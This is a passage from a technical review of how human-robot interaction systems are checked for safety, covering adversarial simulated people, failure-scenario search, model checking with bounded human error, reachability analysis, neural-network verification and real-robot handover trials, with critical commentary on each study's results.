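The larger problem is that a naturalness of 0.8 means the movements resemble those of a simulated person trained to help a robot earn reward. A real patient with a tremor might score low, even though the robot is meant for people like her. He et al. acknowledge that the naturalness measure is only as good as the simulated person, and they recommend using recordings of real people. Such recordings could also go out of date, because people change how they treat a robot after repeated encounters, as Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues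 (2026) discuss in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*.

### Retraining on the failures

He and colleagues used the failures to train a better robot. They picked the adversaries that caused the most harm with a naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8, then kept training the original robot, using these adversaries in 15% of sessions. The table compares this robot with the original and with two trained with existing robustness methods. Success is measured with simulated people who behave naturally.

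| Training method | Area under the curve (lower is better) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 100% |
| Training with three different simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM, which learns a compact description of many people's behaviour | 0.668 | 95% |
| Retraining on failures found by RIGID | 0.473 | 100% |

The paper says the existing methods improved on ordinary training by this measure, but the table shows that PALM did worse. The difference of 0.038 may mean little, because the search involves chance and the table gives no margin of error.

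Retraining reduced the area by a quarter without lowering the success rate. This difference is larger than those between the other methods, but the improvement was measured with the same kind of search that supplied the training examples. The robot may have learned to cope with the adversaries that RIGID tends to produce and still be vulnerable to others. He and colleagues do not report trying the retrained robot with people, which would be a better test.

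*Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) repeatedly finds failures and fixes them. One AI program proposes changes to the scene that are likely to make a robot fail, and another revises the robot's policy. The policy is ordinary code, so the first program can read it to look for weaknesses, whereas RIGID must find a neural network's weaknesses by watching how it acts. The paper's method varies the scene rather than a person's behaviour, so it does not replace an adversarial human model.

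A search for harmful contact would also miss many of the ways learned robots fail around people. *HARP-Bench* (2026) tests robots on handling tasks while a simulated person helps, interrupts or works nearby. Between 60% and 66% of the failures occurred because the robot mishandled an object or could not recover after the person changed something. Collisions accounted for 22% to 27%. Training on demonstrations that included people raised the average score on these tasks only from 0.10 to 0.15. The specification should therefore require the robot to finish the task as well as avoid hitting anyone.

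### Looking for many different failures

The adversaries RIGID produces differ mainly in how natural they are, but an engineer may also want to know which situations cause failures. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, searched for failures that differ in ways chosen beforehand.

One experiment tested *shared control*, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and the robot helps. The person wants to pick up one of two bottles. The robot guesses which one from the joystick movements and moves towards it. In its hand-written model, the user tries to reach her bottle as quickly as possible. The simulated user follows a straight line to her bottle through five intermediate points. The search can shift each point sideways by up to 5 centimetres and can also move the bottles. A scenario's score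 is the number of seconds the robot takes to reach the right bottle, up to a limit of 10.

The search method, MAP-Elites, fills in a grid. One axis is the distance between the bottles, and the other is how far the user strays from the straight line. Each cell holds the slowest scenario found so far with that combination. The method works as follows:

1. Simulate 100 random scenarios and put each in its cell.
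2. Pick a filled cell at random and change its scenario slightly.
3. Simulate the new scenario and find the cell where it belongs.
4. Keep it if that cell is empty or if it is slower than the scenario already there.
5. Return to step 2.

Slightly changing a scenario often moves it into a neighbouring cell, so failures found in one part of the grid can help the search find failures in the next.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared this method with random search and with CMA-ES, a widely used optimiser that concentrates on the most promising region. They ran each method five times, with 10,000 simulations per run. The last column gives the total score divided by the number of filled cells.

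| Method | Cells filled | Total score | Average time per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 48.4% | 7,782 | 6.4 seconds |
| CMA-ES | 38.9% | 7,422 | 7.6 seconds |
| MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 11,216 | 7.1 seconds |

MAP-Elites filled the most cells and had the highest total, as it is designed to do. CMA-ES filled fewer cells, but the scenarios it found in them were slower on average, so it may be the better choice for an engineer who needs only one bad failure. The same pattern held with three bottles and when the second axis measured how rational the user's movements appeared.

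Random search does worst where the user behaves almost perfectly. If each of the five shifts is drawn evenly from its range, the chance that all five are within 1 centimetre of the straight line is 0.2⁵, so only about three of 10,000 random scenarios would include such a user. A tight error bound would allow only these users, so random search gives the least information about the behaviours that matter most. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, notes the same problem with distances between objects, where placing many objects at random almost always gives an average distance close to the expected value.

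The grid also gives estimates of the violation threshold. For any distance between the bottles, the threshold is at most the smallest amount of straying at which a failure appears. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found the failures they expected, when the user strayed a lot or the bottles were close together, but they also found failures with almost no straying. When one bottle stood behind the other and the user steered nearly perfectly towards the far one, the robot stopped at the near one and stayed there.

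They traced this to two causes. The robot's formula lowers the cost of a goal when the arm is close to it, so as the arm passed the near bottle, the robot inferred with high confidence that the user wanted that one. The simulated user also pushed the joystick more gently as the arm approached the next point on her path. Her weak push towards the far bottle and the robot's pull towards the near one cancelled out. Removing the change in cost near a goal solved the problem.

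The second cause lies in the simulated user. Pushing the joystick as hard as possible would free the robot, so a real person could always reach the right bottle eventually, though she would have to push against the robot. Fontaine and Nikolaidis did reproduce some of the failures on a real robot.

They also tested a simpler controller that blends the user's command with the robot's. It could hit an obstacle even when the user steered almost perfectly. If the user steered to pass the obstacle on the left and the robot steered to pass it on the right, the blended command led straight into it.

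The review by Nikolaidis describes several improvements to this kind of search. One method replaces the random changes in step 2 with changes chosen to improve the grid the most. Another trains a neural network to predict the outcome of a scenario, so fewer scenarios need a full simulation. A third generates scenes with a model trained on scenes that people designed, then repairs any that are impossible. This makes the surroundings more realistic, but not the simulated person's behaviour.

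### Realistic people and useful people

A falsifying behaviour found with simulated people has to be realistic to count as evidence about real users. It can also help retrain a robot, provided the robot learns from it. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* that the most realistic simulated people are not always the most useful for training.

Jiang and colleagues built eight kinds of simulated driver for a motorway. Three follow standard traffic formulas, three are neural networks trained on recordings of German motorways, and two accelerate at random. They compared each with real drivers on speed, acceleration, distance to the car ahead and relative speed. In the table, a lower divergence means a closer match.

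| Simulated driver | Average divergence from real drivers | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gipps formula | 0.23 | 0% |
| Krauß formula | 0.29 | 0% |
| Intelligent Driver Model (a formula) | 0.31 | 0.06% |
| Simple neural network | 0.03 | 63% |
| Neural network that outputs a range of actions | 0.10 | 49% |
| Neural network with attention to nearby cars | 0.15 | 45% |
| Random driver | 0.05 | 91% |
| Random driver with wider sideways movements | 0.06 | 98% |

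The driver that matched real people best crashed in 63% of runs, and even the random drivers matched them better than the drivers that almost never crashed. This can happen because the comparison takes each quantity separately. A driver who brakes hard on an empty road and speeds up behind a slow lorry may have a normal mix of accelerations and a normal mix of distances, but combine them dangerously. An engineer checking an adversarial driver against recordings therefore needs to compare how drivers respond to the cars around them, as well as their speeds and following distances.

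Jiang and colleagues then refitted the driver models to separate recordings, trained a self-driving car with each kind of simulated driver, and tested each car with all eight. Cars trained with the crash-prone neural networks often did well, while cars trained with the random drivers did badly. Training with the same kind of driver as in the test was not always best. When the test used the Intelligent Driver Model, the car trained with that model did worse than five of the others.

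The results were similarly mixed when a simulated person handed an object to a robot. The Fréchet distance, a common measure of similarity to human data, ranked the worst of the six training partners first under all 14 settings tested. No measure reliably identified a good partner in both tasks.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a robot learns more from difficult but orderly behaviour than from easy or random behaviour. They have not tested this explanation directly, but it fits the retraining result from RIGID, which used adversaries of moderate naturalness in a small share of sessions. Behaviour too strange to count as evidence against a robot may still be worth including in its training.

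Their overall scores average over all eight kinds of test driver, including the random ones and the networks that crash in about half of runs or more. A car can therefore raise its score by learning to avoid drivers who behave unlike anyone on a real road. The comparison on the Intelligent Driver Model does not have this weakness, because those drivers almost never crash, but they are also simulated.

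## Formal verification with bounded human error

A search over simulated people can miss failures. Formal verification can rule them out, but only if it covers every human behaviour within the error bound. The most direct way is to model the person and the machine simply enough for a computer to check every case.

### Checking every state of a small model

*Model checking* works on a system described by finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values. Each combination of values is a state, and a set of rules determines which states can follow it. The model checker starts from the initial states, follows every rule that applies, and records each new state until it finds no more. If it reaches a state that violates the specification, it returns the sequence of states that led there, called a counterexample. Otherwise, it has proved that the model meets the specification.

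The model has to include the person operating the system. It could let her press any button at any time, but Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012), in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*, point out that many systems can never pass such a test, because a pilot, for example, can always crash the aircraft. The model could instead assume that she always follows the correct procedure, but then the proof does not cover mistakes. Bolton et al. assume that she follows the procedure except for a limited number of mistakes, and this limit is called an error bound.

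They describe the procedure with a *task model*, which divides a goal, such as giving a treatment, into activities and finally into single actions, such as pressing a key. Each activity has conditions for when it may start, repeat or end. Experts write this model by hand, so it is not learned, and the tested machines run ordinary software rather than learned controllers. The method is still relevant because it proves safety for every behaviour within a stated limit on human error.

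A program replaces each action in the task model with a choice. The person can perform the action correctly, or she can make one of four kinds of mistake:

- an omission, in which she leaves the action out
- a repetition, in which she does it again
- a jump, in which she does something that belongs earlier or later in the procedure
- an intrusion, in which she does something that is not part of the procedure

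Each mistake adds one to a counter, and once the counter reaches the maximum, the modelled person makes no more mistakes. Mistakes can combine: swapping two neighbouring steps takes an omission and a jump, so it counts as two mistakes, whereas the factory simulation by Huck and colleagues counts it as one. The method does not cover correct actions taken too early or too late.

### A radiation machine that fires at the wrong power

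Bolton and colleagues tried the method on a model based loosely on the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine has an electron mode for shallow tissue and an X-ray mode for deeper tissue. The X-ray mode uses about 100 times as much beam current and needs a device called a spreader in front of the beam. Under the specification, the beam must never fire at X-ray power without the spreader.

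If the practitioner makes no mistakes, the machine meets this specification. The proof took 0.9 seconds and covered 1,648 states. With one mistake allowed, the checker found this failure in 44 seconds:

1. The practitioner wants the electron mode but presses X instead of E. The spreader moves into place and the machine selects X-ray power.
2. She sees the wrong treatment on the screen, goes back and presses E.
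3. The spreader moves away, but the power has not yet changed.
4. She confirms the treatment, the screen shows that the beam is ready, and she fires it at X-ray power without the spreader.

Only the first key press is a mistake. Everything she does afterwards, including the correction, follows the procedure.

Bolton and colleagues also checked a weaker specification, which requires safety only if she never presses X instead of E. The original machine met it. This proves that, with at most one mistake, every failure involves pressing X instead of E. A falsification search could have found the same failure, but it could not have ruled out others.

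They then changed the design so that the beam becomes ready only when the power is correct. The checker took 47 seconds and visited 114,708 states to prove the new design safe for up to one mistake. It also proved the design safe for up to two, three and four mistakes. The violation threshold is therefore one mistake for the original design and at least five for the new one. These results are exact for the model, whereas a search gives only an upper estimate of the threshold.

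### The cost of allowing more mistakes

Each additional mistake this method allows adds three-valued variables to the model, so the number of states grows exponentially with the maximum number of mistakes. In benchmarks that allowed up to eight mistakes, some proofs took more than an hour and one exceeded the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory, even though the correct procedure had only one or two actions.

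Bolton and Bass, in *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, reduced the growth in the number of states by modelling lapses of attention, in which a person may skip an activity, repeat it or start it at the wrong time. These mistakes need new rules for moving between states but only one new variable, which counts the mistakes. The number of states grew roughly in proportion to the maximum number of mistakes allowed.

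The example is a pump that gives patients pain medication. A practitioner enters the dose, the minimum delay between doses and the hourly limit. The specification requires these settings to match the prescription whenever the pump is running.

| Version | Mistakes allowed | Result | States visited | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pump | 0 | Proved safe | 4.1 million | 2 min 46 s |
| Original pump | 1 | Failure found | 1.6 million | 1 min 10 s |
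| Pump requires a review of the settings | 1 | Proved safe | 43.0 million | 23 min 41 s |
| Pump requires a review of the settings | 2 | Failure found | 98.7 million | 32 min 19 s |
| Procedure requires a review of the settings | 1 | Proved safe | 44.5 million | 30 min 14 s |
| Procedure requires a review of the settings | 2 | Failure found | 3.7 million | 1 min 48 s |

In the original failure, the practitioner forgets to set the delay and accepts the value already on the screen. Requiring a review fixes this when the model allows only one mistake, partly because a practitioner who has already made that mistake is certain to carry out the review perfectly. When the model allows two, she can make another during the review, and the checker found failures. Bolton and Bass call these failures somewhat unrealistic because they involve starting the review activity while the pump is asking for the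 delay. Judging by their description of the model, forgetting the delay both times would also get past the review, and that seems more likely in practice.

The methods for the radiation machine and the pump generate different mistakes, and neither could reproduce the failure found by the other. Bolton, Molinaro and Houser (2019) therefore developed a method that covers both kinds of mistake, described in *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior*. With one mistake allowed, it found both original failures and proved both repaired designs safe. The proof took 2.7 seconds for the radiation machine and almost three hours for the pump, where it covered about 1.2 billion states.

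The computation this method needs also grows roughly linearly with the number of mistakes, but much faster with the length of the task. In the benchmarks, each additional mistake added about 56 states when the task had one action, about 4,500 when it had two, and about 30 million when it had four. A proof may therefore be practical for a short procedure but impossible for a full working day.

A limit on the number of mistakes also treats common and rare mistakes alike. *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior* (Bolton, Zheng and Kang, 2021) proposes giving each mistake a probability, so that the checker can calculate how likely a failure is. The probabilities come from an established method in which experts rate nine working conditions, such as time pressure, experience and time of day. This would help engineers decide which failure to fix first, but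 the accuracy of the result would depend on the experts' ratings.

### Drivers with uncertain probabilities

A human model learned from data can also support a proof. In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*, Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2014) recorded people driving four courses in a simulator. A sensor tracked the drivers' posture, and a phone prompted them to answer calls or texts. The researchers sorted the recordings into 150 groups by posture and the road ahead, then used the steering recorded in each group to predict steering over the next 1.2 seconds.

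They used these predictions to build a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Each state combines a section of road, the car's position on it, and whether the driver is attentive or distracted. For example, if 20% of the paths in a group leave the road, the chain moves to an unsafe state with probability 0.2.

Such a percentage is only an estimate. Sadigh and colleagues therefore gave each state a set of possible probability distributions over the next states, and assumed only that the true distribution is in that set. The sets are convex, meaning any mixture of two distributions in a set is also in it, so the worst case is quick to calculate. The computer works backwards from the end of the road and chooses, for each state, the distribution that makes a failure most likely.

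In an example with invented numbers, the chance of leaving the road is between 2% and 4% on one section and between 3% and 5% on the next. The chance of leaving the road on either section is then at least 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 4.9%, and at most 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05, or 8.8%.

They mainly checked the probability of leaving the road during a right turn followed by a left turn. They also calculated the probability of finishing without swerving, without braking, and without leaving the right-hand lane. As expected, drivers were more likely to leave the road when distracted or when there was an obstacle. The difference between attentive and distracted driving varied from person to person.

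If the chain is correct and the true probabilities lie in the sets, the chance of leaving the road is guaranteed to be no higher than the calculated maximum. Neither δ nor a limit on the number of mistakes gives such a bound on how often failures happen. But the guarantee covers only the driver, because the model includes no robot. Sadigh and colleagues leave adding a controller to future work.

The sets may also be too small. In the simpler of two versions, a "confidence level" of 95% lets each probability vary by 5% of its own value, regardless of how much data supports it. A probability of 10% becomes a range from 9.5% to 10.5%. If that estimate came from 50 recorded paths, its standard error would be more than 4 percentage points. In both versions, a higher confidence level makes the sets smaller, when it would normally make them larger, so 95% is not the probability that the sets contain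 the true probabilities.

### Everywhere a person could go

A pedestrian's position changes continuously, so her movements are hard to describe as a short list of steps. Reachability analysis instead calculates every state she could bring about. If she can walk in any direction at up to 1.4 metres per second, then after three seconds she could be anywhere within 4.2 metres of where she started. A robot that stays out of this circle will not hit her, but in a corridor it may be unable to move at all.

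*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) uses a human model to make the region smaller. In the main example, the model assumes that a pedestrian is walking towards one of two goals. The robot stores a *belief*, a probability for each goal, and updates it as she moves. At each moment, the calculation excludes every direction whose probability is below a cut-off and treats the rest as equally possible. Because her movements change the belief, which affects the directions allowed next, the state includes both her position and the belief.

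They tested what happens when the pedestrian walks to a third goal, midway between the two in the model. A standard predictor that relied on the exact probabilities gave too little weight to the positions straight ahead of her, and the robot collided with her in simulation. The predictor with the cut-off still treated walking straight ahead as likely, and the robot avoided her. They repeated the demonstration with a real robot and a person.

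The calculated region is certain to contain the pedestrian if she takes only actions whose probability, given her true goal, is at least the cut-off, and if each of those actions also reaches the cut-off under the robot's current belief. The belief can therefore be wrong about how likely an action is, as long as it does not exclude anything she would plausibly do.

Even someone who behaves exactly as the model assumes can break the condition on her actions. In the example, her direction varies around the direction of the goal with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. If the belief puts all its probability on that goal, a cut-off of 0.2 per radian allows directions up to about 61 degrees to either side. Under the model, she has a 17% chance of choosing a wider angle at any given moment. A brief turn that wide may not take her outside the region, but the guarantee no longer applies.

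### How long a robot can hold a wrong belief

A robot that updates its human model as it moves may be unsafe until the model matches the person's behaviour. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) calculates the shortest and longest time the model can take to adapt, again including the robot's belief in the system's state.

For example, suppose a robot assigns a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, to the driver turning left, and she is in fact doing so. If each observation is three times as likely when the driver is turning left as when she is going straight, four observations raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. If each observation is only 1.1 times as likely, the same change takes 47 observations. At ten observations per second, the robot needs 0.4 seconds in the first case and 4.7 seconds in the second.

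To find the extremes for all starting states, the computer works backwards in time. Let l(z) be the distance from state z to a target, with negative values inside the target. If f(z, u) is the state that follows when the person takes action u, the closest approach to the target is

V(z, t) = min { l(z), min over allowed u of V(f(z, u), t + 1) }.

Here the target is a belief that assigns at least 90% probability to the truth. The inner minimum describes a person who helps the robot learn as quickly as possible, and replacing it with a maximum describes a person who delays the robot's learning as long as possible.

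In the same formula, if l is the margin before a collision, V is the lowest robustness value that any allowed behaviour can produce. A falsification search looks for this minimum from one starting state and may miss it, whereas the backward reachability calculation finds it for every starting state.

The longest learning time depends on excluding ambiguous actions. In an example by Bansal and colleagues, a pedestrian is walking nearly straight ahead, but the robot starts with a 90% belief that she is moving in random directions. It needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90% confident that she is walking straight. The upper limit exists because actions are allowed only if their probability density meets a cut-off of 0.3 per radian, and random movement gives every direction a density of only 0.16. Every allowed action is therefore evidence that she is walking straight. With a cut-off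 below 0.16, she could keep choosing a direction that is equally likely under both explanations, and the robot might never learn.

Bajcsy and colleagues planned a left turn at a junction using the longest time. An oncoming driver may go straight or turn left, and the self-driving car's plan allows for both possibilities at first and then for only one. The table covers starting beliefs that are right, wrong or evenly split. The figures are averages over many simulations, and a negative gap means the cars overlap.

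| When the car commits | Starting belief | Distance left to the goal | Smallest gap between the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Not used | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| After 0.33 seconds | Right | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| After 0.33 seconds | Even | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| After 0.33 seconds | Wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| After the longest learning time | Right | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
| After the longest learning time | Even | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
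| After the longest learning time | Wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

Waiting for the longest learning time kept the average gap positive and let the car get closer to its goal than a plan that never committed. But the gaps varied between simulations by more than their average, so the table does not show that every run avoided a collision.

The shortest time is useful when the human model may not describe the person at all. In a simulated bookshop, a robot assumed that a pedestrian was walking to the door. If she was not, the robot needed at least 0.9 to 2.7 seconds, depending on where she started, to become 90% confident that its model was wrong. It took longest when she started in a cramped corner, where every direction she could take without hitting anything was also consistent with heading for the door. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that a robot should be more cautious around people in confined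 spaces.

These calculations usually run on a grid covering every combination of the variables. With 50 points per variable, a state with three variables needs 125,000 points. The two cars in the lane-change study have eight variables in total, even without a belief, and would need 39 trillion points. The computer also estimates values between the grid points, so the result is a numerical approximation, and a formal guarantee would have to allow for its error.

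### Building a controller from its failures

The methods so far check an existing controller or human model. The method in Sadigh's thesis that plans against a growing list of behaviours uses falsification to build the controller, an approach called *counterexample-guided synthesis*. Each round ends with a search for the behaviour that gives the latest plan its lowest robustness value. If that value is positive, the loop ends with a proof that no allowed behaviour violates the specification. Otherwise, the method adds the behaviour to the list.

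The proof requires this search to find the true minimum. Sadigh writes both the planning and the search as mixed-integer linear programs, in which all formulas are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Unlike Ipopt, the solver used in the lane-change study, solvers for such problems can show that no better solution exists. However, the equations of motion must be linear, and solving times can grow very quickly with problem size.

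When the number of possible behaviours is finite, the loop always ends. Each plan works against every behaviour on the list, so any behaviour that makes it fail must be new, and eventually there are no new ones left. The loop then returns either a plan with a proof that it works or a proof that no fixed plan works. When there are infinitely many behaviours, such as every possible pattern of acceleration, the loop may never end, because each new plan can fail against a slightly different behaviour.

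Sadigh solves this by accepting plans that violate the specification by less than a small tolerance, ε. Suppose changing a behaviour by some distance changes the robustness value by at most L times that distance. The current plan has a positive value for every behaviour on the list. A new counterexample must have a value of −ε or less, so it lies at least ε/L away from every behaviour on the list. A bounded set can contain only finitely many points that far apart, so the loop must end.

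The resulting plan may still violate the original specification by up to ε. An engineer can correct for this by making the specification stricter by ε. If the cars must stay 2 metres apart and ε is 0.1 metres, she can specify 2.1 metres.

The loop is guaranteed to end, but it could take a very long time. The maximum number of rounds grows roughly as (L/ε)ᴺ for a plan with N steps. If L/ε is 20 and the plan has ten steps, the maximum is about 10 trillion. In Sadigh's example of two cars meeting at an intersection, a few rounds were enough. The controlled car stopped, let the other one pass and drove on.

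Sadigh also describes a faster version that keeps only the latest counterexample. Any plan it returns still has a proof, but the loop can alternate forever between two behaviours, even when there are finitely many behaviours. For a car that replans continually, Sadigh proves that the specification holds indefinitely, assuming that every new search finds a plan.

The other car in this example is a disturbance with a limited range of movement, not a driver with a learned reward function. Adding such a driver would complicate the loop, because under the reward bound the allowed behaviours depend on R*, the reward of the driver's best response, which changes with the car's plan. A behaviour that defeats one plan may therefore be outside the error bound for the next. Keeping it on the list would be safe but too strict, so the loop might report that no plan exists when one does.

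### Proofs about neural-network controllers

A neural network's formula is known exactly, but it is hard to reason about because it has many cases. A common type of artificial neuron outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. If the sign of the input is unknown, a proof has to consider both possibilities. With 100 such neurons, there could be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰.

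*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists several ways to verify neural networks, including logic solvers, mixed-integer programs and reachability analysis. Many tools calculate a simple shape guaranteed to contain every possible output of the network. If that shape contains no forbidden output, the property is proved.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes how CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, verifies neural networks. CORA uses *zonotopes*, shapes with flat sides that record which quantities vary together. If a zonotope is too large to show whether the network is safe, CORA divides the range of inputs or treats the two cases of a neuron separately. It also repeatedly narrows the region that could contain unsafe inputs. A falsification search could start in what remains of that region.

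Such a proof may concern the network alone, for example by showing that an image classifier gives the same answer when the image contains a little noise. When a network controls a car, its output changes the car's state, which becomes the network's next input. A proof that the car keeps its distance has to follow this loop through every time step, and errors in the shapes can build up.

Suppose, for example, that x is a car's position relative to the centre of its lane, each command u is exactly −x, and the next position is x + u. The car then returns to the centre in one step. If x starts between −1 and 1, so does u, and a tool that stores only these ranges calculates that the next position is between −2 and 2. After ten steps, its range is from −1,024 to 1,024, although the car has been at the centre since the first step. A zonotope also records that u is always the opposite of x, so it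 gives the correct answer. In a real network, however, zonotopes still introduce some error because the neurons' formulas are not linear.

Dividing the problem into smaller cases reduces this error. *Branch and bound* divides only the cases that remain unsettled. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies it to neural networks that control nonlinear systems. Its tool, CLIPPER, solved more problems from a 2025 competition for such systems than the best previous tools that work in discrete time steps. This result does not show how large a network or how long a period a tool could handle with an unpredictable person nearby.

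A proof that includes a person must specify which actions she may take at each step. A fixed range, such as how hard another driver can brake, is fairly easy to add, and so is a tube around a predicted path, like the conformal limits described earlier. A bound on a learned reward is harder, because the tool also has to calculate R* for every plan that the controller might choose. It could use a lower bound on R* instead, which only adds allowed behaviours and so cannot make the proof invalid. However, each added behaviour makes a proof harder to find.

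### What is lost when engineers simplify a system

Verification can simplify a neural network by enclosing its outputs in shapes that contain every output the network can produce and some it cannot. If the simplified system is safe with all of these outputs, the original system is safe too. But a failure found in the simplified system may not be real, so the engineer has to replay it in the original.

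A proof may not carry over if the simplified model leaves out something that can really happen. Several of these models do:

- **Timing.** The model of the radiation machine has no mistakes of timing, such as pressing a key too early. It shows that the practitioner can fire before the power has changed, but not how fast she would have to be.
- **Improvisation.** If a practitioner reaches a situation that the task model does not cover, the checker abandons that run. A real person might start again, try something else or give up, and the proof covers none of these.
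- **Changes of attention.** The Markov chain calculates the risk for drivers who remain attentive or distracted throughout the manoeuvre. A driver who picks up her phone halfway through is in neither group.
- **Physics.** The same study uses a linear approximation of a car travelling at about 60 miles per hour. Its predictions may be wrong for sharp turns or hard braking.
- **Gaps between time steps.** A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres in a tenth of a second. If a proof checks the distance only at those intervals, the car could clip another one in between. A larger safety margin can prevent this.

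Other simplifications keep the proof valid but make its result less informative. The pump model classifies each setting only as correct or incorrect. It therefore treats a delay of 59 minutes instead of 60 as the same failure as a delay of one minute, and the checker may return either.

Falsification can test whether a simplification matters. The engineer proves the property for the simplified model, then searches a more detailed simulator for violations under the same error bound. If the search finds one, the simplified model has left out something important, and the violating run helps to identify it.

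## Trials with real people and robots, and crash records

Even a detailed simulator is a model, so a failure found in one may never happen with a real robot and a real person. A real trial may also expose a failure that the model left out. A few research groups have checked for both problems by repeating a simulated task with real robots and people.

### One handover, three methods

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, studied one handover task using formal verification, simulation and trials with people. A humanoid robot called BERT 2 picks up an object, holds it out and announces that it is ready. It then lets go only if its sensors detect that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling. The study was not a search for falsifying behaviours, because the robot does not predict what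 the person will do next and the participants were trying to cooperate. But it shows how much the results of the three methods can differ for the same robot, and why.

The specification required at least 95% of handovers to succeed in a factory, or 60% in a research laboratory.

| Method | First result | Result after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Almost 100% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% of 100 runs | 87.8% of 500 runs |
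| Trials with ten people | 88% of 100 trials | Not repeated |

The formal verification used PRISM, a model checker that calculates the probability that a requirement holds. In the first model, the person did everything right and each sensor reading was correct 95% of the time. A sensor that wrongly reported "not ready" could keep taking readings until 100 seconds had passed, so the handover almost never failed.

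The simulation exposed a gap in this model, because the simulated robot sometimes dropped the object before the person took it. However, it did so far too often, in about 20% of runs. When Webster and colleagues had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times, it failed only three times.

The trials with people then revealed causes of failure that neither model had included. Of the 12 failures, two were drops and three happened because the tracking system lost the object. In the other seven, the person pulled too gently for the robot to detect. The simulated person had always pulled with at least 5 newtons of force, so Webster and colleagues lowered this minimum to 1 newton. They also made the simulated object and arm more realistic, and made the simulated tracking system lose the object at the rate seen in the trials.

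The formal model was harder to correct. Entering the measured sensor error rates changed almost nothing, because they were rates of failure per handover, but the model applied them to each reading and let the sensors try again. When Webster and colleagues allowed each sensor only one reading, the success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding the drops lowered it to 88.2%, and adding a rare software crash lowered it to 88.0%.

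The close agreement at the end is weaker evidence than it looks. The final figure from the formal model is simply the product of four success rates:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880.

The first three come from the trials with people, so the model was almost certain to reproduce the result of those trials. The simulator was tuned to the same data. Webster and colleagues give the combined result as 87.9% ± 0.1%, but the ±0.1% reflects only how closely the methods agree. If the 100 trials were independent, 88 successes would mean the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 93%. They probably weren't independent, since one participant accounted for four of the 12 failures. A stronger test would use the corrected models to predict the success rate for a new group of people.

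### What each method missed

In one of the 500 later simulations, the robot's control program crashed because its motion planner did not respond in time. This never happened in the 100 trials with people, but such a rare event would usually not occur in that many trials. The crash may have happened only because the simulation put a heavy load on the computer. Webster and colleagues could not rule out a crash on the real robot, so they kept that possibility in the formal model.

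Two other requirements limited the robot's speed, which the formal model did not represent. The robot was supposed to start slowly, but it failed to do so in 20 of 98 trials with people and in 63 of 500 simulations. It was also supposed to keep its hand speed below 250 millimetres per second whenever it was within 10 centimetres of the person, and it did so in all 90 trials that could be judged. The simulations did not test this rule because the robot and the person never came that close.

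The requirement most relevant to falsification was that the robot must not let go if the person is not ready. PRISM calculated that the robot would meet this requirement with probability 1. But in the model, the person was always ready and the sensors never mistook an unready person for a ready one. Webster and colleagues had set that error rate to zero because no such error occurred in the trials, but none could have occurred because every participant was ready every time.

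The simulations apparently did not fill this gap. The automatic check recorded 53 runs in which the person was not ready and the robot correctly held on, but it counted a person as ready only if the sensors detected this. The sensors missed a pull in 32 runs and a hand in 21, which adds up to 53, so the person was apparently ready in all of these runs but went unnoticed. None of the three methods tested what the robot does when someone looks away or lets go at the wrong moment.

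### A faster search and four failures on a real arm

The grid search by Fontaine and Nikolaidis needed 10,000 simulations of a task lasting a few seconds. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) extended the search to a task that takes a couple of minutes, in which a person labels three packages while a robot arm stamps them. The robot guesses which package the person is heading for and moves towards a different one.

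To save simulations, Bhatt and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the outcome of each scenario:

1. One set of networks predicts where the person's hand and the robot arm will spend their time.
2. Another network uses these maps to predict how long the task will take and which cell of the grid the scenario belongs in.
3. The search runs on these predictions, which are cheap, and collects scenarios that look slow and varied.
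4. The simulator runs a selection of them, and the true results go into the final grid.
5. The networks train on the new results, and the process repeats.

Only simulated results enter the final grid, so a bad prediction wastes a simulation but cannot create a false failure. This matters because only 2–4% of predictions put a scenario in exactly the right cell. Most were several cells off, but close enough to spread the search across the grid.

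The table gives the total score after 10,000 simulations. A higher total means the search filled more cells or found slower scenarios for them. CMA-MAE is a newer algorithm related to MAP-Elites.

| Search method | Joystick task | Package task | Package task, also varying the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned predictor | 21,043 | 112,962 | 120,790 |
| Learned predictor, using its gradients | 21,400 | 106,875 | 106,573 |
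| CMA-MAE | 17,972 | 87,400 | 120,687 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 81,006 |
| Random search | 9,647 | 62,377 | 65,514 |

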